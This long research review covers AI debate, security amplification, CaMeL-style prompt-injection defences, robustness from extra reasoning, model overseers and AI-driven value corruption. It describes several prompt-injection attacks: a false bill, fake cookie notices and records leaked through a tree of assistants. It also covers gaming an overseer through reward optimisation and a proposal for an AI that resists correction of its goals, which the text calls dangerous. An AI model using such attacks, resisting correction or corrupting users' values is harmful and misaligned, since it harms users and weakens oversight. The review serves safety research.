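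Without stability, Bob can defeat true arguments as well as false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claim, but it is still unknown whether most important questions have such evidence. An error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem of an earlier version, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

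The guarantees also depend on some other conditions:

- Alice knows how to answer the smaller claims in her honest arguments correctly.
- Bob has much the same knowledge and skills as Alice, so that she can't see a flaw that is invisible to him.
- Training leads both systems to play the game well.
- Human judgments at the bottom of the tree are right.

The last condition matters most for Yudkowsky's and Langlois's objections. In the discussion of the protocol, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely. The reply separated two questions: whether the full tree of human judgments would give a safe answer if somebody carried it out, and whether the debate reaches the same answer by a shorter route. The protocol mainly addresses the second question. If the full tree would run an attacker's program, or turn a description of the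 user's wishes into a target, an efficient way of checking it would reproduce the failure.

Barnes admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original difficulty was telling good long arguments from bad ones. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

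Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with the protocol, in *When Debate Fails*. They used two copies of a small language model as Alice and Bob and asked them questions about long passages of text, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Alice and Bob either learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the best strategies in theory and those that training actually finds, and argue that the models' size was not the only cause. But the small model had only about a billion parameters and, before training, sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result gives reason to doubt the assumption that training works, but leaves open how a much stronger model would do.

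Other forms of debate have had better results. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training on math problems with known answers, with another model as judge. When a single model trained directly for the judge's approval, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the scores. This is good evidence that an opponent can make a judge harder to fool, but it doesn't show that the opponent could find the one false step in an obfuscated argument.

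### Why few people discuss security amplification now

A reader of the reprinted 2016 proposal asked why security amplification and meta-execution had almost disappeared from discussion. The reader had searched LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, and found one passing mention in three years. Someone speaking only for themselves replied that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well itself. Another reader asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason for the decline in research on iterated amplification. Neither exchange settles the matter, but both suggest that the problem lies in how the whole tree behaves rather than in the weaknesses of the people in it.

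The same objection came up in a 2025 forum exchange. One participant suggested that many simulated copies of a researcher, each working for three months, could together produce what a single copy would produce in six. A critic answered that some work can't be sped up this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. If the copies work one after another instead, each has to fit everything it has learned into a message for the next.

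The designers could avoid this bottleneck by giving every copy a tiny task, such as imitating a single logic gate in a computer. But Yudkowsky's objection about good people and the Turing machine would still apply, since combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. The critic added that Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it "did not work at all". This overstates the failure, since Ought's volunteers did solve some problems, though much more slowly than people working alone.

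The participant who had made the suggestion didn't defend it for long, saying it was only an illustration and probably a very inefficient method. The participant instead expected people to train AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Those systems would then find better ways to make their successors safe, so people had little need to work on schemes like amplification themselves. The critic asked why a system that did well on checkable tasks should be trusted to judge whether its successor was safe, which nobody can check in the same way. The participant replied that people could examine how the system changes its mind when it gets new evidence, and trust it if it did so as reasonably as the most reasonable humans and showed no sign of serious misalignment.

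## Do language-model systems that hide or divide their input resist attack?

Nobody has tested security amplification at scale, but two of its ideas have close counterparts in defences for language models. One is that whoever decides what to do should not read untrusted text. The other is that an agent should become harder to attack as it spends more computation on a decision. Researchers built these defences for assistants that read e-mail and use the web. The comparisons with Christiano's proposals are this report's, except for one that FAR AI makes.

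Both defences deal mainly with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it should only read. For example, an assistant might forward the whole inbox to a stranger because an e-mail contained an instruction to do so.

### A planner that never reads the input

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting a language-model assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as sending e-mail. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model handles that text only through labels, such as "$email-summary-1".

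*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then follows the correct steps but sends the document to that address instead of Bob's.

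Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, appeared in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and send him a reminder about a meeting, it works like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the e-mail as a variable that the privileged model never sees.
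3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns something in the format of an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, these tags guard against attacks on the data, while the split between the two models guards against attacks on the plan.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written in advance. It can send the reminder, refuse, or ask the user.

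Each part has a rough equivalent in meta-execution, except the interpreter's checks.

| Part of CaMeL | Equivalent in meta-execution | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The copy at the top | CaMeL trusts the user's request, while meta-execution hides that too |
| Variables | Closed pointers | The privileged model can't open a variable, but a copy can open a pointer |
| Quarantined model | Copies that read small pieces | The quarantined model may read the whole untrusted text |
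| Tags and policies | None | Meta-execution relies on the copies' judgment |

CaMeL therefore limits the damage from a corrupted reader but does not prevent the corruption. The intruder's file that led a copy to call it harmless could lead the quarantined model to do the same. CaMeL could stop the file from triggering an e-mail or a deletion, but the company would still hear that its network was secure. This is a serious gap for iterated amplification, which is meant to produce answers and trains the next model on them.

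The tags do solve a problem that Langlois's hostile contract raised, because CaMeL's interpreter would automatically track which figures came from the contract.

The planner in FIDES, a related design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also keeps untrusted results in variables, but it can inspect them through answers in a restricted format. In this respect, FIDES is closer to meta-execution. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", an attacker has very little room to write anything persuasive. A small set of possible messages protects Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer in the same way.

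### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the material the assistant reads. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original result as 67% of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that in its own run of the released code, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) without any attacks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.

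The policies probably account for much of this loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models, with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, it completed 66 of 96 runs, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With them, it completed only 36 of 96 runs but blocked all 588 attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, so separating the planner from the data was usually enough to defeat it.

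CaMeL is also less capable because it has to plan before it sees any data. An ordinary assistant that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can do this only if its plan already allows for it. Dai similarly objected that in low-bandwidth oversight, an overseer who can't see the context often doesn't know what to ask.

Planning ahead is harder still for an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for possible events, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

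One advantage of a complete plan is that software can check it before any of it is carried out. Nikolaou and colleagues' system looks for any path through the plan that breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planner, which can then repair the plan.

Google uses a compromise in Chrome. The main planner still reads web pages, but a separate model, which Google says was partly inspired by CaMeL, checks the actions it proposes. According to Google Cloud, this second model receives only basic information about each action and can veto it. Like a low-bandwidth overseer, it is hard to manipulate but can miss problems that this information doesn't reveal.

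*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that general-purpose assistants built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. It recommends restricting what an assistant can do once it has read untrusted text. That restriction suits a company that wants a safe booking assistant, but Christiano wanted a system that could answer any question.

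### Attacks that still work

Some attacks succeed without adding any new action to the plan. A user might ask the assistant to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker might replace that file with a false bill. The user did request a payment, and software that tracks only where data came from can't tell a false bill from a real one. It can block every payment based on a file, but then the assistant can't do the task. Garby and colleagues built an assistant that may mark untrusted data as acceptable when the task requires it. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through a false bill like this one.

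Foerster and colleagues found a similar weakness, which they call "branch steering", in their computer-using system. An attacker places a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the system clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. They tried having a second, independent model check each click, but altered pixels in an advertisement could make a wrong click look right to both models.

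One failure in the banking tests looks like a small, accidental version of Langlois's attack. The user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool it named. The file then worked as a program, so without policy checks the attacker could use its contents to choose which tools were called.

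Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tags. For example, if a policy blocks an action only when a customer's balance is above a certain amount, a refusal reveals that the balance is above that amount. CaMeL retries failed plans without tracking what the failures reveal, so an attacker could extract the whole balance one bit at a time.

The failure most relevant to amplification occurs when several protected assistants work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a small tree of three assistants, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One assistant fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to e-mail them to an outsider. The top assistant inserted the summary into its request to the third, which handled messages. The third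 treated everything from the top assistant as a trusted instruction, so it sent the records to both Julie and the outsider.

Saunders warned about this route through sub-questions in 2018. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such tree has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy splits every request into a plain instruction and a set of closed variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. Meta-execution's messages are similarly split into text and pointers, but nothing stops a copy from opening a pointer and repeating what it read.

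The researchers tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo for trees of assistants, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant had its own protection, and none with the remedy. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each assistant lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points, and the remedy lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

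These results are excellent against a fixed set of attacks, but one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model tested in a large public competition.

### Does thinking longer make a model harder to attack?

FAR AI's 2023 analysis, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early reason to doubt that such systems resist attack. It compares amplification to the search that the Go program KataGo, like AlphaZero, runs before choosing a move. FAR AI's researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo 99% of the time when KataGo didn't search, but lost when KataGo searched just 32 positions. A later adversary exploited a deeper weakness and won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are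 enough for KataGo to play far better than any human.

Results for language models were more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason before they answer. In the main experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage next to it. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

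Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others came from a second model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. The success rate of both kinds of attack fell towards zero as the target model spent longer thinking. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. The models were not specially trained to resist these attacks or warned about them, which is close to Christiano's requirement that security amplification work without anyone identifying the weakness first.

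Longer thinking did not always help:

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke them.
- A "think less" attack persuaded the model to answer quickly. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- On problems where a model thought for far longer than usual, attacks succeeded more often. The model seemed to be stuck in an unproductive loop, which the researchers call "nerd sniping".
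- An attacker with access to the model's internals could still succeed by optimising enough of the input directly.

The first exception matters most for amplification because "stay corrigible," unlike "ignore this passage," is not a clear rule, and many of the questions an overseer must answer involve value judgments.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five thinking levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack, but here the average number of attempts roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

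Later studies have found both larger and smaller benefits from extra computation. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that it made smaller open models more robust too, but that longer reasoning made models easier to attack if the reasoning steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, which is similar to an assumption Christiano made about people.

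*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies harmful requests whose parts are scattered through a long text. In tests on OpenAI's open GPT-oss models, the share of safe responses rose from 27% with little reasoning to 65% with a medium amount and 80% with a lot. These models often failed to connect the parts even with all of them in the input, and a copy in meta-execution would receive only one part.

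More reasoning by the target helped much less against an attacker that had learned from experience. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a model trained to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded on 19.4% of first attempts when the target reasoned a little and 17.6% when it reasoned a lot.

All these experiments test only the amplification half of Christiano's loop. Nobody in these studies checked whether the added security would survive distillation.

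### When the overseer is a model

FAR AI suggested that people may have weaknesses like those of neural networks, but that the weaknesses in people are harder to find because human experiments are expensive and the brain's workings are hidden. Replacing the human overseer with a model removes both obstacles to finding weaknesses.

If 1,000 copies of a model each answered a question every ten seconds, they could answer Christiano's 100 million test questions in about twelve days, compared with fifty years for his ten human testers. But 10³⁰ questions would still take far too long.

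Someone also has to decide whether each answer is a failure. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler described a 2022 Redwood Research project that ran into this limit. The team trained a model to reject any story continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors then wrote examples with injuries that the model would miss, using a score that showed how close they were to fooling it. GPT-3 reworded their examples to produce more, but people still had to check the ones the model did not reject. Training on these examples gave some protection against similar attacks, but Ziegler thought other attacks would probably still work and called the results "a little bit disappointing".

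An adversary gains just as much from unlimited questions. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker's success rate against the model that reasoned a lot rose from 17.6% with one attempt to 43.6% with ten. A human overseer would probably become suspicious after the third or fourth strange message, but a model that starts afresh each time can't. An adversary who has a copy of the overseer can practise in private and use only the attack that works. Practising on a different model may also be good enough, because language models share many mistakes.

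Developers can keep the overseer's weights secret and limit how many questions outsiders ask. They can't restrict the model in training this way, because it has to learn from the overseer's judgments. If the model is rewarded when the overseer approves of its output, training becomes a search for the overseer's weaknesses, and this search can be quick. FAR AI's adversary started with no knowledge of Go and learned to beat KataGo with as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. It needed 6% to beat a version that KataGo's developers had strengthened.

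## Can amplification protect people's values as well as their answers?

An amplified system could answer every question honestly and accurately and still harm its users, because what people read and become able to do can change what they want. Wei Dai uses the term "human safety problems" for the ways people, like machine-learning systems, can fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. One is value corruption, a change in a person's values that they would not endorse on careful reflection.

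Imagine a man who asks an AI assistant every evening for advice about his elderly father. After a year he believes that he owes his father nothing, and he stops visiting. He may have reasoned his way to something true, or hundreds of agreeable replies may have gradually weakened a value he held. He would probably describe the change the same way in either case, and the assistant may never have told him anything false.

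### How a helpful AI could do it

In two forum posts in December 2018, Dai argued that an AI could corrupt its users' values while sincerely trying to help them. A powerful assistant could quickly take people outside the familiar situations in which he trusted their judgment. He described several ways this could happen:

- The AI gives people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up.
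- It offers options that part of a person's motivation can't resist, such as far stronger versions of addictive video games and social media.
- While trying to find out what a person likes best, it in effect searches for inputs on which their values misfire.
- When someone asks for help with a moral question, it produces an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Searching for what someone likes can be risky. If an assistant tests 10,000 possible hobbies on a model of its user and recommends the one with the strongest predicted response, that hobby may suit the user unusually well or may exploit a weakness, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

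Dai acknowledged that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI. He expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up technology more than our understanding of how to handle it. In one of his examples, an AI does what its users want and is superb at developing nuclear weapons, but is only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries have this AI, they will probably get nuclear weapons sooner, even though everyone would prefer that nobody develop them.

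An AI that is unsure what its user wants can normally ask. Dai pointed out that the question itself might corrupt the user's values, so an AI that asks too freely may cause harm. But an AI that avoids all such questions may be unable to decide anything, or may settle for poor choices that seem safe.

### Attackers can measure their success

Other people's AIs could also corrupt someone's values on purpose. Dai expected a world with many AIs serving different owners. Each owner could gain by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

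He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily tell whether they have succeeded. A political movement could send 1,000 versions of a message to different people and count the donations each version brings in, and an AI could learn from those counts. Someone building a defence has no such count and would have to label each message as manipulation or useful information, which is hard because good arguments change minds too. Blocking all outside messages would stop the manipulation, but it would also cut people off from conversations that help their moral views develop.

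A defender could try to check whether people later regret the change. But regret may take years to appear, and a thorough attack would prevent it.

Dai also thought that people with simple, fixed values would be easier to protect. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but this isn't an option for someone who is uncertain about morality and hopes to learn. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, so good intentions would not necessarily stop people from manipulating each other.

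Rohin Shah saw deliberate corruption as one example of the wider danger that powerful AIs with rival owners could do terrible things, much as nuclear-armed states could today. He preferred to prevent that situation, though he admitted this seemed very hard. Dai replied that AIs might avoid open conflict by cooperating or even merging. But the terms would probably reflect how strong each side was beforehand, which would again favour people whose values are simple and easy to defend.

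### Can a person's values be wrong by their own standard?

One reader questioned whether value corruption makes sense at all. An image classifier that calls a vase a cat is wrong because the object is a vase, but a person's values have no such outside check. If they are themselves the standard, it is unclear how they could be wrong. The reader added that every basic value is arbitrary, since no further reason supports it, and expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations instead of ranking them at random.

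Dai had no formal answer, but a value that someone learned as a child, or can defend with a deep philosophical argument, seemed less arbitrary to him than one that appeared because a cosmic ray hit their brain. He thought random reactions to strange situations were more like the cosmic ray case. He also suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of the world, so an input can do damage by distorting that picture. Many ineffective charities, in his view, may work like adversarial examples for the part of the mind that judges how much we are helping.

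Another reader argued that nobody can solve the problem if people can never recognise the inputs that corrupt their values. If people can recognise them, the reader said, then their full set of values was never fooled, and an AI with an accurate model of those values wouldn't be fooled either.

This dilemma leaves out the fact that people sometimes recognise a bad influence only years later, or only once they are away from it. The man who stopped visiting his father might be horrified after a month without his assistant. His values would then have been wrong by a standard he accepts, even though he wasn't applying it at the time. This answer works well when a person's later judgment is reasonably stable, but less well when careful reflection could lead them to quite different conclusions depending on what they happened to read first.

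### The overseer and the user

Christiano replied to the discussion of Dai's posts by distinguishing two roles that people play in iterated amplification. The overseer helps train the system to reason corrigibly. Designers need an overseer only because nobody understands corrigible reasoning well enough to write it down, and Christiano thought enough theoretical progress could make the overseer unnecessary. The user is the person the finished system helps. Designers can't replace the user with someone better trained, because the system is supposed to find out what this particular person "really" wants.

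The scheme can't work unless the overseer is safe. Christiano expected to achieve this partly by training overseers and partly by using them in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses, most of which he thought nobody could remove. For users, he suggested different measures:

- research into how people should deliberate and what corrupts their values
- AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want
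- institutions, policies and default settings that put less pressure on people's values
- more influence for unusually wise people

He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before they were capable enough.

The distinction surprised Dai. Christiano's *Corrigibility* had mentioned only an overseer, and its argument about a basin of attraction seemed to require the same person to train the AI, receive its help and supply its preferences. Dai asked whether the argument still applied if the AI served someone other than its overseer.

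Christiano answered that the overseer might be an engineer at Google and the user a customer called Alice. The engineer trains a general system to answer questions corrigibly. When Alice makes a request, the system has to work out what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice. The engineer has already trained it on questions like this, so no new person replaces the overseer after training. Christiano accepted that the agent would be imperfectly corrigible to Alice, because Google's engineers have imperfect motives.

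Dai pointed out that company policy would also limit Google's system. It would not tell Alice how to hack into a bank or let her modify it or shut it down, although corrigibility originally meant accepting such control. He suggested calling the system "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead. This is a fair description. Whether the system protects Alice's values depends on whether the company tries to protect them and can afford to.

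### Where security amplification stops

Security amplification protects the overseer but not the user. However finely the tree divides a question, the user still reads the whole assembled answer.

Even if the scheme worked perfectly, a man who asked it what he owes his father could get a very convincing moral argument that is wrong. This could happen even if no attack had reached any of the copies and all of them were honestly trying to help, because they imitate a person with ordinary moral intuitions who may never have considered the question in such depth. Security amplification makes it harder to find an input that turns the copies against him, but it doesn't improve their moral reasoning.

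The user also remembers each conversation and brings every small change in his views to the next evening's. A copy in the tree starts afresh with each question, so nothing it reads can change it for long.

A secure system could still give him some protection. It could screen messages from hostile AIs. It could also use Christiano's test for dangerous arguments, showing him a record of how an argument would persuade him before he reads it. He might notice that the argument works by repeating one grievance in fifty forms. But the test catches only methods of persuasion that he already disapproves of. To protect him further, the system would need to distinguish good moral arguments from ones that are merely persuasive.

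Christiano did not claim to have solved this problem. He agreed with Dai that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He called their disagreement mild and said it was mostly about which problems were more important and easier to make progress on. He thought he was better placed to work on building AI that tries to help its users.

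### Training the supervisors

Shah hoped that developers could train the people supervising AI not to have human safety problems, partly because this would make the technical work much easier. Supervisors might learn to be more cautious and more humble about their moral views.

Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) explains why he doubted this would be enough. He thought a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and listed five ways that might happen:

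- People solve the important questions in advance and build the answers into the AI.
- They learn how philosophical reasoning works and program the AI to do it.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
- AIs that are corrigible to their users keep those users safe until people eventually find the answers.

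Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about changes in their own values, as many researchers already do. If they told the AI about this worry and were careful enough, it would try not to corrupt them.

Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so their AIs usually have to satisfy users as well as careful overseers. A user who wants something risky can go to another company. If all the companies agreed to refuse such requests, they would hold enormous power over everyone else, and that power could corrupt them too. He added that people can want to be careful without knowing how.

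Shah agreed that the concentration of power was a problem, but he still hoped that most power would lie with overseers and that governments would prevent users from seriously harming other people. If a question might corrupt whoever heard it, he thought the AI could wait to ask until it and the overseer had developed a theory of value corruption. That is sensible when the question can wait, but Dai expected a fast-moving world to raise many urgent questions. Shah eventually said he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from his newsletter summary.

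### People in a safe place

Dai proposed relying on idealised humans. He imagined a detailed simulation of a person's brain in a familiar and supportive virtual world, with other simulated people for company. Hostile AIs couldn't reach these people, and they would face new experiences only when they were ready. The AI would aim to do what they would eventually conclude was right.

Simulating all this would take too much computing power at first, so Dai suggested that the AI begin by learning from real people, whose views are good evidence of what the idealised humans would think. Once it was powerful enough, the AI would work out the idealised humans' conclusions directly. If the real people had become corrupted in the meantime, it could then discard what it had learned from them.

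Shah said he would often trust people living through a situation more than people judging it from a safe distance. Christiano answered that the idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgment. Dai gave the extreme example of waterboarding, which they could try once they had found a safe way to do it. Shah then withdrew his objection.

Other objections are harder to answer. The simulated people might realize they were in a simulation and behave differently, or they might put their own interests ahead of those of the real people they represent. One commenter noted that the simulated people would have the same weaknesses as anyone else, with only their surroundings to protect them. If the simulation were inaccurate, their judgment might even be worse than that of the people they replaced.

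Dai's proposal also conflicts with corrigibility. He thought the AI should protect itself from real humans early on, in case they had become corrupted in a way it couldn't detect. He also thought it should resist any attempt by them to change its ultimate goal. If the designers had described the idealised humans badly, the AI would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. This seems dangerous to build into a first attempt.

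### Learning how to do philosophy

Dai's other hope was progress in metaphilosophy, which studies what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. People understand mathematical reasoning well enough for computers to check proofs. With a similar understanding of philosophy, an AI might be able to distinguish good moral arguments from persuasive ones, and perhaps even undo existing value corruption. The AI could work out what is good, so its designers wouldn't have to know.

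One commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that if a grand theory of society recommended killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong would be a valuable safeguard. Dai replied with a case where instinct is untested, in which someone playing a computer game discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He asked whether it would be wrong to turn the game off, and whether it would matter if the player saved it first but never planned to resume it, or if another computer was running identical creatures. Leaving the game on could also be wrong, since it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai concluded that instinct and reflection should check each other.

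Shah thought that a corrigible AI could help its overseer with metaphilosophy, and that the large amount of philosophical writing might make the subject easier to automate. Dai answered that philosophy has no equivalent of the experiments that can show when science has gone wrong, so people might not notice an AI's help leading them astray. He also expected companies to spend much more on technical ability because customers want it. In a later forum exchange, another participant agreed that these problems were important but was more optimistic about waiting for smarter AIs to help. That plan depends on people being able to recognise good philosophical help.

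Dai still considered the problems unsolved in November 2025, when he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He says they are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains open, but won't be held back by problems they don't understand. His list of problems covers iterated amplification and corrigibility, power that corrupts people, and intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI. He wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making them all legible to the right people. In the comments, he said that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and attempted solutions, but that he himself was not convinced the solutions worked.

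In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai warned that defending people against manipulation by AI might require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades.

### What happens in real conversations

Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier measured what people believed or chose over a short period, so they say little about lasting changes in what people value. The largest study of everyday use is *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

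A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, a conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion but stayed in charge, moderate if the AI became the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

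In the next table, the rates of severe potential for distortion come from *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the study. The table also shows how often Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distortion had actually happened, which could appear in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
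|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 would have severe potential to distort value judgments. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

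In the conversations about values, the AI often judged someone in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user what to do. Users almost always asked for this and rarely argued with it. These conversations resemble the case of the man and his father much more than a hostile attack, since the AI was trying to help and the user wanted its opinion.

Finding no actual distortion of value judgments is weak evidence that none happened. The method could detect it only if a user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss the man who stopped visiting his father, because he doesn't think anything went wrong. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

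The study also can't show that Claude caused lasting changes. It examined single conversations, did not measure anyone's values before or afterwards, and had no comparison group. Someone who asked Claude to judge their partner might otherwise have heard the same thing from a friend.

Among conversations on which users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, though this may partly reflect changes in who gave feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Separately, a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for distortion. Developers who train an assistant on people's immediate approval could therefore unintentionally encourage such responses.

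A better test of value corruption would follow people for months, randomly ask some of them to use an assistant less, and measure everyone's values throughout. This could show whether the assistant had changed what people cared about. The researchers would still need to know what each person would endorse on careful reflection to decide which changes were corruption, and Dai doubts that anyone yet knows how to find out.
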